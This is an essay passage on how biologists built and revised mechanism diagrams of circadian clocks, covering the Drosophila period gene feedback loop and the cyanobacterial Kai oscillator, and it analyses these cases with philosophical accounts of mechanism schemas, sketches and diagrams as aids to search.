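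Figures like these display a causal contrast by putting normal and mutant flies side by side. The reader is meant to attribute the difference to the mutation, which is safe only if nothing else differs. But in the graphs of emergence, the mutants are males, while the normal flies are females that carry two other mutations as visible markers. Konopka and Benzer report in the text that these females had the same rhythm as normal males of the original strain, but the figure alone doesn't show this.

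Konopka and Benzer used another set of contrasts to ask whether the three mutations were in the same gene. A female has two X chromosomes, so she can carry a different mutation on each. Females with the short-period mutation on one X and a normal gene on the other had a period of 21.9 hours. If the arrhythmic mutation were in some other gene, females with the short-period mutation on one X and the arrhythmic mutation on the other would have one normal copy of each gene, and their period should also be near 22 hours. It was 19.5 hours, the same as in females with two short-period copies. They concluded that all three mutations appeared to affect the same gene, now called *period*.

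### A rhythm in the gene's messenger RNA

The mutants had shown that the gene affected the rhythm, but not how. Other researchers cloned the gene 13 years later, but its function remained unclear, as *PERspectives on circadian cell biology* recounts. According to the Nobel Assembly's *Discoveries of Molecular Mechanisms Controlling the Circadian Rhythm* (2017), one proposal was that PER worked like a pump, building up a gradient across a membrane until light-sensitive channels released it. Another was that it helped join cells together.

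Cloning made it possible to measure what the gene produced. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash collected flies at regular intervals, extracted the RNA from their heads and measured how much *per* mRNA it contained. They used RNase protection, an assay in which researchers add a labelled strand that pairs with the target mRNA, then an enzyme that destroys unpaired RNA. The surviving pairs form bands on a gel, and a darker band means more mRNA. Bechtel and Abrahamsen name this method correctly in their text, but their caption describes the resulting images as Western blots, which detect protein.

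In normal flies on 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness, *per* mRNA rose late in the day and peaked around when the lights went out. It stayed high for five to eight hours and reached its lowest level an hour or two before the lights came back on. The peak came earlier in the short-period mutant and later in the long-period one. In constant darkness, the mRNA cycled about every 24 hours in normal flies and about every 20 in the short-period mutant. Bechtel and Abrahamsen give no such figure for the long-period mutant, so the match between mRNA and behaviour is better documented for the short-period flies.

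None of the 1990 graphs plots mRNA and behaviour together. Hardin and his colleagues noted in the text how similar their results were to Konopka and Benzer's, and left readers to make the comparison. *Circadian Fluctuations Of Period Protein Immunoreactivity In The CNS And Visual System* (Zerr, Hall and colleagues, 1990) reports similar evidence for the protein. The researchers stained flies for PER and found that mutations and changes in lighting usually affected its cycle much as they affected behaviour.

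In an earlier study, *A biological clock in Drosophila*, Young, Jackson and colleagues looked for a rhythm in the gene's expression through a day of light and dark but detected no oscillation in the synthesis of its RNA. A flat line on a graph may mean that nothing is changing or that the method missed the change.

### Why matching rhythms are not enough

The mutants showed that *per* influences the fly's clock, and the mRNA graphs showed that *per* expression cycles, but these results did not establish that the cycling helps to keep time. A mutation that speeds up the clock will speed up everything the clock controls, including any genes it switches on and off. The cycling of *per* mRNA could therefore have been only an output of the clock, like the hour hand of a mechanical clock, which moves with the period of the mechanism but can be removed without affecting the timekeeping.

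Konopka's thesis describes two cases in which a rhythm and the clock behind it did not change together. In one, Colin Pittendrigh selectively bred early-emerging and late-emerging flies for many generations, until he had two stable lines that emerged at different times. He then gave both lines short pulses of light and found from their responses that the basic oscillator was the same in each, so the breeding had changed the timing of the behaviour without changing the clock.

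The second case is the arrhythmic mutant. Konopka found that these flies emerge rhythmically if the temperature rises and falls every day, but that the rhythm dies away once the temperature is constant. He took this as support for Pittendrigh's idea that flies have two oscillators, one of which keeps time and drives the other. The mutation seemed to have removed the driver and left the driven one fairly intact. In a normal fly both would have the same period, so a graph of either would match the fly's behaviour equally well.

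To distinguish a driver from something it drives, researchers have to change one and see what happens to the other. The Nobel Assembly describes such an experiment from the 1990 paper. In a mutant that makes no working PER, *per* mRNA did not cycle, and supplying normal PER restored the cycle. This showed that the mRNA rhythm depends on PER and led Hardin and his colleagues to propose that the protein feeds back on its own gene. But we would expect the same result if PER were essential to a clock somewhere else in the fly and that clock drove the *per* mRNA rhythm, because stopping the clock would also stop the rhythm.

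A later experiment made that alternative much less likely. Zeng, Hardin and Rosbash (1994), in *Constitutive overexpression of the Drosophila period protein inhibits period mRNA cycling*, made flies constantly overproduce PER, but only in certain light-sensing cells of the eye. The cycling of *per* mRNA was suppressed in those cells and continued in other cells that express the gene. If a clock elsewhere had simply been driving the cycling in the eye, it should have continued there too, because the rest of the fly still had its rhythm. This is good evidence that PER acts on its own gene's expression inside the cell, though possibly through several intermediate steps.

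The 1990 graphs also could not reveal a gap between mRNA and protein. PER peaks several hours after its mRNA, and researchers had mostly attributed the delay to what happens to the protein after the cell makes it. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *P-body sequestration of clock transcripts delays repressor synthesis to set circadian period*, found another cause. As *per* mRNA builds up, it collects in P-bodies, clusters of RNA and protein in the cytoplasm, and the cell translates little of it. The effect is strongest around the time the lights go out, when the mRNA curve peaks, so a high point on the mRNA graph is a poor guide to when the cell is making the protein. When Xiao and colleagues reduced the amount of one P-body protein, the mRNA escaped and PER accumulated earlier.

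## Drawing a first mechanism diagram from a general schema

By 1990, biologists had linked the *per* gene, its mRNA and its protein to the fly's daily rhythm, but they still needed a hypothesis about how these might fit together to make a clock. One way to form one is to start from a general pattern familiar from other mechanisms and look for parts that fit it.

### Schemas and sketches

Machamer and colleagues call a pattern of this kind a mechanism schema. They define it as a "truncated abstract description" of a mechanism, which scientists can fill in with known parts and activities. Their example is a diagram that James Watson, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, published in 1965. Its core is:

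DNA → RNA → protein

In the schema DNA → RNA → protein, the first arrow stands for transcription and the second for translation. The schema omits nearly everything about how cells carry out these steps and doesn't specify a particular gene or protein.

A biologist fills in these details to explain a particular case, such as haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Near the start of the gene for one of its chains, the DNA strand that the cell copies has the bases CTC. In transcription, C pairs with G and T with A, so the mRNA has GAG, which the cell translates as the amino acid glutamic acid. In people with sickle cell disease, the DNA strand has CAC instead. RNA uses U where DNA would have T, so the mRNA has GUG, which the cell translates as a different amino acid, valine. With the schema filled in, a biologist can predict the change in the protein from the change in the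 DNA.

A schema with little detail doesn't necessarily apply to many cases. "RNA → DNA → RNA → protein" is about as sparse as Watson's schema, but it holds only for retroviruses, such as HIV, while Watson's holds for most protein synthesis in most species. According to Stinson's *Back to the cradle*, many readers have missed this side of the account and think it has no place for abstraction.

A mechanism sketch is a description of a mechanism with gaps that nobody can fill yet, such as unknown parts or activities, or whole missing stages. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of protein synthesis that showed where the energy came from and where in the cell the amino acids joined together. The diagram was a sketch because it had no step that put the amino acids in the right order.

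Watson's 1954 diagram did have such a step. He adapted an idea from the physicist George Gamow and proposed that the bases of RNA formed holes of different shapes, each of which fitted a particular amino acid. The order of the holes would then fix the order of the amino acids. This was plausible but wrong. Most of the RNA in a cell is in the ribosomes, the particles where proteins form, and biologists found that its base sequence was very similar in species whose DNA was very different. Holes of nearly the same shapes could hardly produce the different proteins these species make. Unlike Zamecnik's diagram, which was incomplete, Watson's could not have been corrected by adding detail, because it was mistaken about how the ordering worked.

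### Connecting the stages

Machamer and colleagues require a complete description of a mechanism to have no gaps, which means each stage must produce the next. In a diagram with stages A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities. A biologist who knows all about A and B but can't name the activity that leads from A to B hasn't explained how B comes about.

Their main example is how a nerve cell lets in sodium ions when it signals. The inside of a resting cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. When the voltage rises in one stretch of the membrane, nearby sodium channels open and sodium ions flow in, which raises the voltage further. This description leaves out why a change in voltage would open a channel.

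Machamer and colleagues fill the gap with details of the channel's structure. Part of the channel protein is shaped like a corkscrew and carries evenly spaced positive charges. The rising voltage repels these charges and makes the corkscrew turn, which opens a pore through the membrane. The protein then bends, moving other sections into the pore. The charges on these sections let sodium through and keep other ions out.

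The description can stop there because neurobiologists accept repelling, turning, bending and diffusing as basic. Machamer and colleagues sort the basic activities of molecular biology and neurobiology into four kinds:

- Geometrico-mechanical activities include turning, bending and fitting together.
- Electro-chemical activities include attracting, repelling and bonding.
- Energetic activities include diffusion from a higher concentration to a lower one.
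- Electro-magnetic activities include the conduction of impulses along nerves.

Knowing these kinds helps researchers fill gaps as well as decide where to stop. If they know what sort of activity a stage needs, they can look for a part capable of it. Francis Crick, Watson's collaborator, reasoned that the bases of RNA were well suited to form weak bonds with one another. He therefore proposed that small RNA molecules carry the amino acids into position by pairing their bases with those of another RNA. Biologists later found these molecules, which they call transfer RNAs.

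### Three strategies for building a hypothesis

In *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, Darden (2002) describes three ways to build a hypothesis about an unknown mechanism. She drew them from historical cases and offers them as advice, without claiming that the scientists in those cases consciously reasoned in these ways.

Schema instantiation means choosing a schema and making it more specific. In a selection schema, for example, variants arise, something in the environment challenges them, and some do better than others. A biologist can fill this in with finches whose beaks differ in size and a drought that leaves only hard seeds, to explain why stout beaks become common. An immunologist can fill in the same schema with immune cells that make different antibodies and an infection that makes the cells with matching antibodies multiply.

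Researchers often take their schemas from similar mechanisms in their own field or a neighbouring one. More distant comparisons seem less useful for discovery. Crick compared the ribosome to the head of a tape recorder reading a tape, but Darden knows of no evidence that this helped anyone discover what ribosomes do. She also cites the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who studied molecular biologists in their laboratories and found that they used distant comparisons to make a point or to teach new staff.

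In modular subassembly, the researcher puts together components already known from other mechanisms. The discovery in 1970 of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, let biologists propose new kinds of mechanism. In 1988 John Cairns and his colleagues reported that bacteria seemed to produce useful mutations in response to need. They suggested that a bacterium might make varied RNA copies of a gene, detect which one worked, and use reverse transcriptase to copy it back into its DNA. They never specified how the bacterium would detect the successful copy. The enzyme's existence was not evidence that bacteria used it this way, and biologists later found that it played no role.

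Chaining means reasoning from a known stage to the one before or after it. Watson and Crick reasoned forward from the structure of DNA, in which each base pairs with only one other, to how the molecule could copy itself.

Zamecnik and his colleague Mahlon Hoagland reasoned backward from the finished protein. The bonds between its amino acids are strong and take energy to form, so they expected the preceding stage to contain amino acids in some high-energy form. They isolated this form and found, to their surprise, that it was associated with RNA. Meanwhile, molecular biologists were reasoning forward from DNA, and the two groups met at RNA. Zamecnik later compared this to building a transcontinental railway from both ends.

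A clock has no natural first stage to begin such a chain from. Darden suggests that in a cyclic mechanism, researchers can start from any stage they can isolate.

### Filler terms and boxes

A hypothesis can sound more complete than it is if it relies on what Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls "filler terms". These are words such as "activate", "inhibit", "encode" and "process" when they name an activity without describing it. "Regulates" is also a filler term in the statement "PER regulates *per*", which would be true if PER blocked transcription, made the mRNA break down faster, or changed the fly's behaviour in some way that affected the gene.

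Craver accepts filler terms that everyone recognizes as placeholders, or that a scientist could replace with the details on request. A geneticist who writes that DNA "codes for" a protein can explain the steps involved. A filler term becomes a problem when people forget that it is provisional and think they understand the process. Neuroscientists sometimes dismiss people who publish diagrams full of unexplained boxes as "boxologists".

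In *Mechanisms and Models*, Darden (2008) uses the colours of boxes to describe how much researchers know about a component. For a black box, they know neither the component nor its function. For a grey box, they know or suspect the function but not what performs it. For a glass box, they have good evidence for the component and can see how it works. When Konopka and Benzer found their mutants in 1971, everything between the *per* gene and the fly's rhythm was a black box. By 1990, whatever carried the influence of PER back to its own gene was a grey box, because researchers were fairly clear about its role but didn't know what it was.

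The series doesn't cover every kind of ignorance. A grey box stands for a known function, and researchers fill it by looking for a part that could perform that function. In the 1980s, researchers knew of PER but not its function, so they had to find out what it did.

### The feedback diagram of 1990

Hardin, Hall and Rosbash (1990), in *Feedback of the Drosophila period gene product on circadian cycling*, proposed a feedback loop in which PER's activity causes its own mRNA to cycle. Their schema was negative feedback, which scientists already knew could produce oscillations. Hardin and his colleagues filled it in with PER as the product and transcription and translation as the steps that produce it. Their diagram has question marks because they didn't know how the feedback worked.

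Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe the alternatives in the diagram. The feedback could come from PER itself, from another compound that PER generates, or from some behaviour of the fly that depends on PER. It could inhibit either the transcription of *per* or the translation of its mRNA. A simplified version looks like this:

```
            transcription              translation
per gene  ----------------> per mRNA ----------------> PER
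                 ^                          ^
                 |                          |
                 ?                          ?
                 |                          |
                 +-------- inhibition ------+
                               ^
                               |
                               ?
              PER itself, or another compound,
              or a behaviour of the fly
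```

With three possible origins and two possible targets, there are six simple versions of the loop.

A reader can follow the steps and see roughly what any of the six would do. When there is little PER, the cell transcribes the gene and translates the mRNA freely, so PER accumulates until the feedback slows production. Existing PER breaks down, so the amount falls, the inhibition weakens and production speeds up again. The diagram doesn't show the breakdown of molecules, so the reader has to supply that step. A reader can also infer that the cycle should stop in a fly with no working PER, as it does. But the diagram gives no quantities, so it can't show whether a cycle would last 24 hours or two hours.

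Because all six versions predict a similar rise and fall, biologists couldn't choose between them just by measuring the cycle more carefully. They needed experiments on the steps with question marks. Bechtel and Abrahamsen don't list the experiments, but some are easy to work out from the alternatives.

| Possible origin of the feedback | What an experimenter could check |
|---|---|
| PER itself | Whether PER is present where it would have to act, which is the nucleus for transcription and the cytoplasm for translation |
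| Another compound that PER generates | Whether supplying the compound slows the expression of *per* in a fly that has no PER |
| A behaviour that depends on PER | Whether preventing the behaviour stops the mRNA cycle |

Experimenters could identify the target by measuring how fast cells make new *per* mRNA at different hours. If the feedback acts on transcription, this rate should fall after PER accumulates. If it acts only on translation, cells should keep making mRNA at the same rate but make less protein from it.

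Hardin and his colleagues already had some reason to favour transcription. They had seen the amount of mRNA rise and fall, and slower translation would reduce the amount of PER without directly changing the amount of mRNA. Feedback on translation could explain the mRNA cycle only with a further assumption, such as that mRNA breaks down at a different rate when the cell translates less of it.

The origin of the feedback took longer to settle. In 1994 Zeng and colleagues wrote that there was still no direct evidence that PER affected its gene's transcription from inside the cell. Their experiment with excess PER in the fly's eye cells made the behavioural route unlikely but left open whether PER acted directly or through another compound. Biologists eventually found that PER enters the nucleus and inhibits transcription there, with the help of other proteins.

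### What question marks can and cannot mark

Bechtel and Abrahamsen take question marks in a diagram as a sign that researchers are still using it to think. Anyone who draws a mechanism has to connect each operation to its neighbours, and a researcher who doesn't know how two operations connect can put a question mark between them. The question mark may mark a gap or one of several possible ways to fill it. Either use is more honest than writing a filler term, because no reader could mistake a question mark for an explanation.

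Researchers can put question marks only where they know something is missing. The 1990 diagram had a question mark for the route from PER to its gene, but no place for the partner protein that PER turned out to need, because biologists had no reason yet to think it existed.

Sheredos and Bechtel argue that drawing a possible mechanism is an achievement even before anyone knows whether it is the actual one. Evidence and strategies such as Darden's rarely determine a single design, so the scientist has to imagine one that fits the evidence and could in principle produce the phenomenon. The 1990 diagram supports their point, since six designs fitted the evidence more or less well. The diagram was useful because it narrowed an open question about how flies keep time to a few alternatives that biologists could test.

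### Diagrams as organizers of search

Burnston (2013), in *Mechanistic Diagrams as Search Organizers*, gives a more general account of how such diagrams help. He treats scientific reasoning as a search through possibilities about the system, such as which parts it might have and what they might do, and through experiments that scientists could perform on it with the methods they have. He claims that a diagram connects these two searches. Researchers can look at each mark to recall what they know about that part, and use the connections between marks to work out which experiments would be informative. Since everyone in a field can look at the same diagram, it also helps people with different expertise work on the same problem.

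One of his examples is a simple diagram from 1986. David Welsh and his colleagues drew a circle for a signal from the clock, an arrow to a box for waking, and another arrow to a box for the start of activity. They labelled the delay before waking *w* and the delay between waking and activity *a*, so activity begins *w* + *a* after the signal. If the two delays vary independently, the start of activity should vary more from day to day than the time of waking, because it depends on both.

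Welsh and his colleagues found the opposite in mice. The time of waking differed significantly from day to day, but the start of activity didn't. The variance of a sum, a measure of how much it varies, shows how this could happen:

Var(*w* + *a*) = Var(*w*) + Var(*a*) + 2 Cov(*w*, *a*)

The last term is negative if *a* tends to be short when *w* is long. Suppose the signal comes at 6.00 and a mouse wakes at 6.10 one evening and 6.25 the next, but starts running at 6.40 both times. Then *w* rises from 10 minutes to 25, while *a* falls from 30 to 15, and the sum stays at 40.

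Welsh and his colleagues considered two explanations. A mouse that wakes late might be better prepared and start running sooner, which would leave the arrows as they were. Or the clock might control activity directly and waking only indirectly, which would mean redrawing them. These ideas led several members of the group to run an experiment in which they controlled when the mice could use their running wheels. They found that restricting running to certain hours shifted the clock itself, and concluded that activity also feeds back on the clock, which would add an arrow from the activity box to the circle. Many other researchers adopted the idea.

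Burnston's other main example concerns a missing part. In 1999 Jay Dunlap published a diagram of the mammalian clock with a question mark beside PER, because he expected PER to have a partner. In flies, that partner is a protein called TIM. The same year, Kazuhiko Kume and his colleagues proposed that the partner in mammals might be a different protein, CRY. They showed that the amount of CRY depends on one of the clock's activating proteins, that CRY can block the activation of clock genes, and that CRY and PER bind to each other and enter the nucleus together. PER's partner would need these properties if Dunlap's diagram was right about the rest of the clock.

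Kume and his colleagues cited Dunlap's article several times, and Burnston infers that they were working from the model in its figure. This is likely, but they could have learned the same model from the article's text. The case shows that they used a model with a marked gap to guide their search, but not that the gap had to be in a drawing. De Duve's memory of Claude's diagrams is better evidence on that point, because he recalled the diagrams themselves. Burnston presents his cases as illustrations and says that a successful narrative doesn't prove his theory. He suggests that psychologists could test it by tracking people's eye movements or by changing a diagram's form and seeing how their reasoning changes.

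### When a borrowed schema misleads

The search for PER's partner also shows how a schema from one organism can hold back research on another. In flies, CRY detects light for the clock. When biologists altered CRY in mammals, the animals' clocks still adjusted to light. Because CRY didn't do the job it does in flies, its function was unclear, and Dunlap left it out of his diagram. The diagram had a question mark for a missing part, which CRY would later fill. Another group then removed both versions of the *Cry* gene from mice, and the animals lost their rhythm completely. This result showed that CRY mattered to the mammalian clock, and the question mark suggested where it might fit.

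Early research on protein synthesis had a more serious problem of this kind. Biochemists knew that cells build many compounds by a general scheme in which enzymes and energy turn starting materials into a high-energy form, and then into the product. As Darden points out, this scheme has no role for RNA or DNA, which are neither starting materials nor products when a cell makes a protein. The scheme led biochemists to look for the high-energy form of the amino acids, which does exist, but gave them no reason to look for whatever put the amino acids in order. They came across RNA only because it was attached to what they had isolated.

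A borrowed schema is sometimes correct but incomplete. Biologists had worked out how bacteria control the genes for digesting lactose. A protein called a repressor binds to the DNA and keeps the genes off until lactose binds to the repressor and makes it fall away. Darden describes how biologists can adapt this schema to the genes for making tryptophan, an amino acid. Bacteria need these genes when tryptophan is scarce, so in the adapted schema the repressor binds to the DNA only when tryptophan is attached to it. Such a repressor exists, but it couldn't explain some experimental results. Biologists eventually added a separate mechanism to their account, attenuation, which fine-tunes production of the enzymes that make tryptophan and has no counterpart in the lactose system.

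These cases support Burnston's claim that a diagram can organize a search, but they also show that the search can be organized around the wrong parts. A question mark is most useful when the rest of the schema is right. If the schema has no place for an important part, researchers may fill every question mark and still miss it. Even a well-tested schema may fail in a new organism, as the feedback schema did when biologists applied it to the clock in cyanobacteria. Failed predictions can reveal the problem, as they did with tryptophan. Experiments that don't depend on the schema can also help. Konopka and Benzer had no diagram of the clock when they discovered *per*, and because they caused mutations at random, they didn't have to guess what kind of part they would find.

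## Revising the diagram as experiments come in

By 2001, biologists could fill in the question marks in the 1990 diagram of the fly clock. Bechtel and Abrahamsen compare it with a diagram from a 2001 review by Harmer, Panda and Kay. The later diagram has several new parts but keeps the original loop.

### New parts in the fly clock

PER itself carries the feedback by acting on transcription. Experiments showed that PER needs phosphate groups attached to it before it can enter the nucleus, and that it enters joined to its partner, TIM. But neither protein has a region that binds DNA, so they couldn't be blocking the gene directly. Instead, they turned out to stop another pair of proteins, CLOCK (CLK) and CYCLE (CYC), from binding to the promoter of *per* and switching transcription on.

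The 1990 diagram allowed six simple loops. The one in which PER inhibits transcription was closest to the truth, but none of them included TIM, CLK or CYC.

The new proteins raised new questions. The amount of CYC stays the same all day, but the amount of CLK rises and falls. Something has to time that rhythm, which suggested a second feedback loop acting on the *clk* gene. In simplified form, the 2001 diagram looks like this:

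```
 CLK + CYC ---switch on---> per and tim genes ---> PER + TIM
     ^                                                 |
     |                                                 |
     +----------------------block----------------------+

 ? ---> clk gene ---> CLK

 clock ---> ? ---> rhythms in other genes
```

The upper question mark stands for whatever binds to the promoter of *clk*, and the lower one for the route by which the clock controls other genes. The upper one could not have appeared in 1990, because nobody had yet found *clk* in flies.

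Xiao and colleagues discovered that P-bodies hold back *per* mRNA, which delays its translation. The discovery revised the translation step, which the 1990 diagram showed as a plain arrow and nobody had marked as doubtful.

### A borrowed loop in cyanobacteria

The feedback loop survived all these changes to the fly diagram, but a similar loop proposed for cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria, lasted only seven years.

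In 1998 Masahiro Ishiura and colleagues reported that three genes, *kaiA*, *kaiB* and *kaiC*, seemed to produce the daily rhythm of cyanobacteria. They had found the genes by screening mutants with abnormal rhythms. They proposed that the bacteria keep time with a feedback loop like the one in animals.

Sheredos and Bechtel reproduce their diagram. A rectangle on the right stands for the DNA, and arrows for transcription and translation lead from it to a hatched box on the left, which contains the Kai proteins. Lines for activation and inhibition run back from the proteins to the genes. The hatching means that the contents of the box are poorly understood, though a newcomer might take the box for a compartment of the cell. X and Y stand for unidentified parts of the clock, α and β for unidentified proteins that bind DNA, and a question mark follows the word "Interactions".

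Ishiura and colleagues included X, Y, α and β, which nobody had seen, because the schema required them. For proteins to feed back on their genes, something must bind the DNA, and for the loop to oscillate slowly, something must delay it.

They had four kinds of evidence for the loop:

- The mutations that disturbed the clock were in the *kai* genes.
- The cell expressed the *kai* genes rhythmically.
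- The mutations changed the rhythm of that expression.
- Disabling any of the three genes, or making the cell overexpress it, abolished the rhythm.

This evidence makes it very likely that the *kai* genes are essential to the clock, but it supports the loop much less strongly. If the Kai proteins kept time in some other way, and the clock then controlled the *kai* genes along with many others, all four findings would be just as likely. Biologists had faced the same problem with *per* mRNA in flies.

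Two members of the group, Hideo Iwasaki and Takao Kondo, published a fuller diagram in 2000. By then biologists knew that KaiC takes phosphate groups from ATP and attaches them to itself (autophosphorylation). KaiA speeds this up, while KaiB slows it down and helps KaiC lose phosphates it already has. Iwasaki and Kondo therefore removed the question mark after "Interactions". They also added newly discovered proteins, such as SasA and CikA, which later became important in research on how the clock sends and receives signals.

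The details that Iwasaki and Kondo added about the Kai proteins were well supported and made the diagram look more secure. But none of them tested the borrowed loop, because the proteins would interact in these ways whether or not the clock kept time through their effect on the genes.

Kondo's group tested the loop in 2005. Jun Tomita and colleagues kept the bacteria in darkness, or gave them drugs that block transcription or translation. This stopped the cells from making new protein, so a loop that runs through the genes could not operate. KaiC still gained and lost phosphate in a daily rhythm, which showed that the gene loop was not necessary for the rhythm. Masato Nakajima and colleagues then mixed the three Kai proteins with ATP in a test tube, without any genes, and found the same rhythm, so the proteins and ATP were sufficient to produce it.

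Sheredos and Bechtel conclude that the loop model appeared to be false, but it would be more exact to say that one claim in it was false, namely that the Kai proteins' feedback on their own genes generates the rhythm. The proteins do affect the expression of those genes, so the lines running back to the DNA were correct. The false claim was in the accompanying text, and a reader could not have got it from the arrows alone, because the drawing did not distinguish arrows the clock depends on from arrows it could do without.

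The gene loop may still play some part in timekeeping. Biologists had reported that bacteria without a working *kaiA* gene lose their circadian rhythm altogether. But Kawamoto, Ito and colleagues (2020) found in *Damped circadian oscillation in the absence of KaiA in Synechococcus* that the activity of the promoter for *kaiB* and *kaiC* in such bacteria still has a weak rhythm of about 24 hours, which then dies away. The rhythm depends on *kaiB*, *kaiC* and *sasA*. Since SasA helps carry the clock's signal to the genes, feedback through gene expression might be able to produce a weak rhythm by itself, though not the steady one that the 1998 diagram was meant to explain.

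The cyanobacterial case suggests looking early for an experiment that blocks the whole loop, because researchers can fill in the details of a borrowed schema successfully for years even if the schema is wrong. Tomita and colleagues could run theirs without knowing what α and β were.

### Two explanations of a one-way cycle

After the 2005 results, biologists understood the new clock mechanism less well than the one they had given up. They knew how gene loops could oscillate, but not how a protein could gain and lose phosphate in a steady 24-hour cycle.

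KaiC can carry a phosphate at two neighbouring places in its chain of amino acids, a serine at position 431 (S) and a threonine at position 432 (T). It can therefore have a phosphate on neither site, on T only, on both, or on S only. In 2007 Michael Rust and colleagues reported that KaiC passes through these states in a fixed order:

```
  neither ------> T only
     ^               |
     |               v
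  S only <------ S and T
```

T both gains and loses its phosphate before S does. The order matters because the total amount of phosphate can't indicate the time, since it passes through the same value twice a day, once rising and once falling. But "T only" is common while the total is rising and "S only" while it is falling, so the state of the KaiC molecules shows which half of the cycle the clock is in.

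The drawing of four states in a ring doesn't explain why KaiC keeps going round it. Each reaction in the ring can in principle run backwards. If nothing pushed KaiC in one direction, the mixture would settle at constant proportions of the four states and the clock would stop. In 2007, two groups published diagrams that showed what might push it.

Tetsuya Mori and colleagues had used electron microscopes to see which Kai proteins were bound together at different times of day. They proposed that KaiC changes shape once it has gained phosphate and bound KaiB. In its new shape, which they labelled KaiC*, it would resist gaining phosphate and tend to lose it. According to Sheredos and Bechtel, there was little evidence for this change of shape. There was more evidence for another part of the diagram, the exchange of KaiC molecules between the rings of six that they form. Mori and colleagues showed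 this exchange, which would help keep all the rings in a cell synchronized.

Rust and colleagues proposed that KaiA, while active, causes KaiC to gain phosphate. When enough KaiC has reached the "S only" state, it joins with KaiB to shut KaiA down, and KaiC loses phosphate until little of it is left in that state. KaiA then becomes active again and the cycle restarts. This is negative feedback, as in the fly, but it doesn't involve genes.

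Both groups supported their diagrams with computational models that oscillated, so both mechanisms were possible. They disagreed on one step: why KaiC stops gaining phosphate in the second half of the cycle. If KaiC has changed and no longer responds to KaiA, adding more KaiA should make little difference. If KaiC still responds but KaiA has been shut down, adding more should restart phosphorylation. Rust and colleagues chose between the diagrams by testing this step. They added extra KaiA during the second half, and the phosphate on KaiC rose immediately. Biologists soon widely accepted their proposal.

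Their diagram also left much to find out, especially how long each step takes. *A protein fold switch joins the circadian oscillator to clock output* (2015) reported that KaiB can fold into two shapes and rarely takes the active one. It binds KaiC and captures KaiA only in that shape, and the wait for the change provides a delay that the clock needs to match the length of the day. Mori and colleagues had also proposed an important change of shape, but in KaiC. The line that Rust and colleagues drew from KaiB to KaiA now stands for a small mechanism with its own parts and timing.

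Even the arrow for phosphorylation remained partly unexplained. AZoLifeSciences' *Scientists Uncover Cyanobacteria’s Circadian Clockwork* (2025) reports that how the phosphate attaches to KaiC was still a key open question after years of research. A team led by Yoshihiko Furuike, Shuji Akiyama and Toshifumi Mori studied KaiC without the other two proteins to make the reaction easier to observe. Every diagram since 2000 had included this step, and biologists had worked out the rest of the cycle without knowing its details.

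### Three drafts of one figure

Published diagrams show researchers' conclusions, but usually not how they reached them. A group at the University of California, San Diego, gave philosophers the drafts of a figure from a paper on the cyanobacterial clock. Burnston, Sheredos, Abrahamsen and Bechtel analysed the drafts in a 2014 paper, and *Constructing Diagrams to Understand Phenomena and Mechanisms*, by Sheredos and Bechtel, gives dates for many of them.

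The biologists wanted to know how the clock signals the time of day to the genes. Nearly all genes in these bacteria follow a daily rhythm, and most belong to one of two classes. The published paper, *Active output state of the Synechococcus Kai circadian oscillator* (Paddock, Boyd and colleagues, 2013), describes class 1 promoters as most active at dusk and class 2 promoters as most active at dawn. (Sheredos and Bechtel reverse these times.) Its first figure shows the four states of KaiC in a ring, with a dotted arrow from each to the word "Output?", since any of the four might have been the signal.

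To find out which one was, Paddock and colleagues used bacteria that glow when a chosen promoter is active. They first removed KaiC, expecting the class 1 promoter's activity to settle at a low or middling level. It stayed at its normal peak, while the class 2 promoter stayed at its lowest level. A working clock must therefore suppress class 1 genes and activate class 2 genes at certain times of day.

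They then gave these bacteria altered versions of KaiC, each of which permanently imitated one of the four states. To measure the effect of each version, they subtracted the glow of bacteria with no KaiC from the glow of bacteria with that version. This let them identify the signal without knowing how it reached the genes. Only the version that imitated "S only" had an effect, lowering the activity of the class 1 promoter and raising that of the class 2 promoter. It had no effect in bacteria that also lacked KaiA and KaiB, and Paddock and colleagues found that the signal requires KaiB.

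This result was hard to fit with the route biologists believed the signal took, from KaiC to SasA and then to RpaA, a protein that controls promoters. According to Sheredos and Bechtel, the imitation of "S only" did not affect that route. In bacteria without RpaA, class 1 promoter activity stayed low and class 2 promoter activity stayed high, the opposite of what happened without KaiC. Bacteria without either RpaA or KaiC gave the same result as bacteria without KaiC alone. Paddock and colleagues concluded that there were two routes from the clock to the genes, and that RpaA opposed the signal from "S only".

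They began writing in October 2012 and submitted the paper in June 2013. In between, they drew the mechanism in three main formats.

| Draft | What it showed | Why they dropped or kept it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | KaiC's cycle, with lines from the "S only" state that inhibit class 1 promoters and activate class 2 promoters | Dropped because it left out RpaA |
| March to early April 2013 | All four states of KaiC, a circle for RpaA's own cycle, and lines leading to a wave that stood for gene expression | Dropped because it was hard to read and did not show what RpaA did to each class of promoter |
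| From 11 April 2013 | One circle for KaiC and one for RpaA, drawn twice, once for each class of promoter | Kept, and published with small changes |

The second format was unusual in making readers switch between two ways of reading space halfway across the figure. On the left, the position of a state on the page meant nothing, although proteins drawn touching were bound in the cell. On the right was a wave that any circadian researcher would recognize as gene expression over several days, but it had no axes. The group drew seven variants of this format before abandoning it.

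A version from December 2012 showed all four states of KaiC. The January version kept only the relevant one, the March version brought back the other three, and the April version removed them again. Sheredos and Bechtel think the first sketch kept influencing the group. They also suggest a simpler reason why the three states returned, which is that the biologists now had a second route to draw, and it had to start somewhere in KaiC's cycle.

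The published figure is clearer than the March drafts, but still hard to follow. RpaA and the "S only" state are most active at different times, so RpaA mostly opposes a signal that is already weak, but two circles joined by lines don't make this obvious. The figure also shows RpaA activating class 1 promoters directly, as well as blocking the signal that inhibits them. The experiments give little support to the direct arrow, because class 1 promoter activity stayed high in bacteria that had neither KaiC nor RpaA.

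Later experiments have supported KaiB's central role in this figure but undermined another part of it. *A protein fold switch joins the circadian oscillator to clock output* traced the connection between the clock and its output to KaiB's change of shape, which fits Paddock and colleagues' finding that the signal requires KaiB. But biologists now generally think that the Kai proteins control RpaA through SasA around dusk, which adds phosphate to RpaA, and through CikA later in the night, which removes it. If this is right, the signal from the "S only" state goes through RpaA, and the separate route in the 2013 figure was probably a mistake.

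### Whether redrawing changes what scientists think

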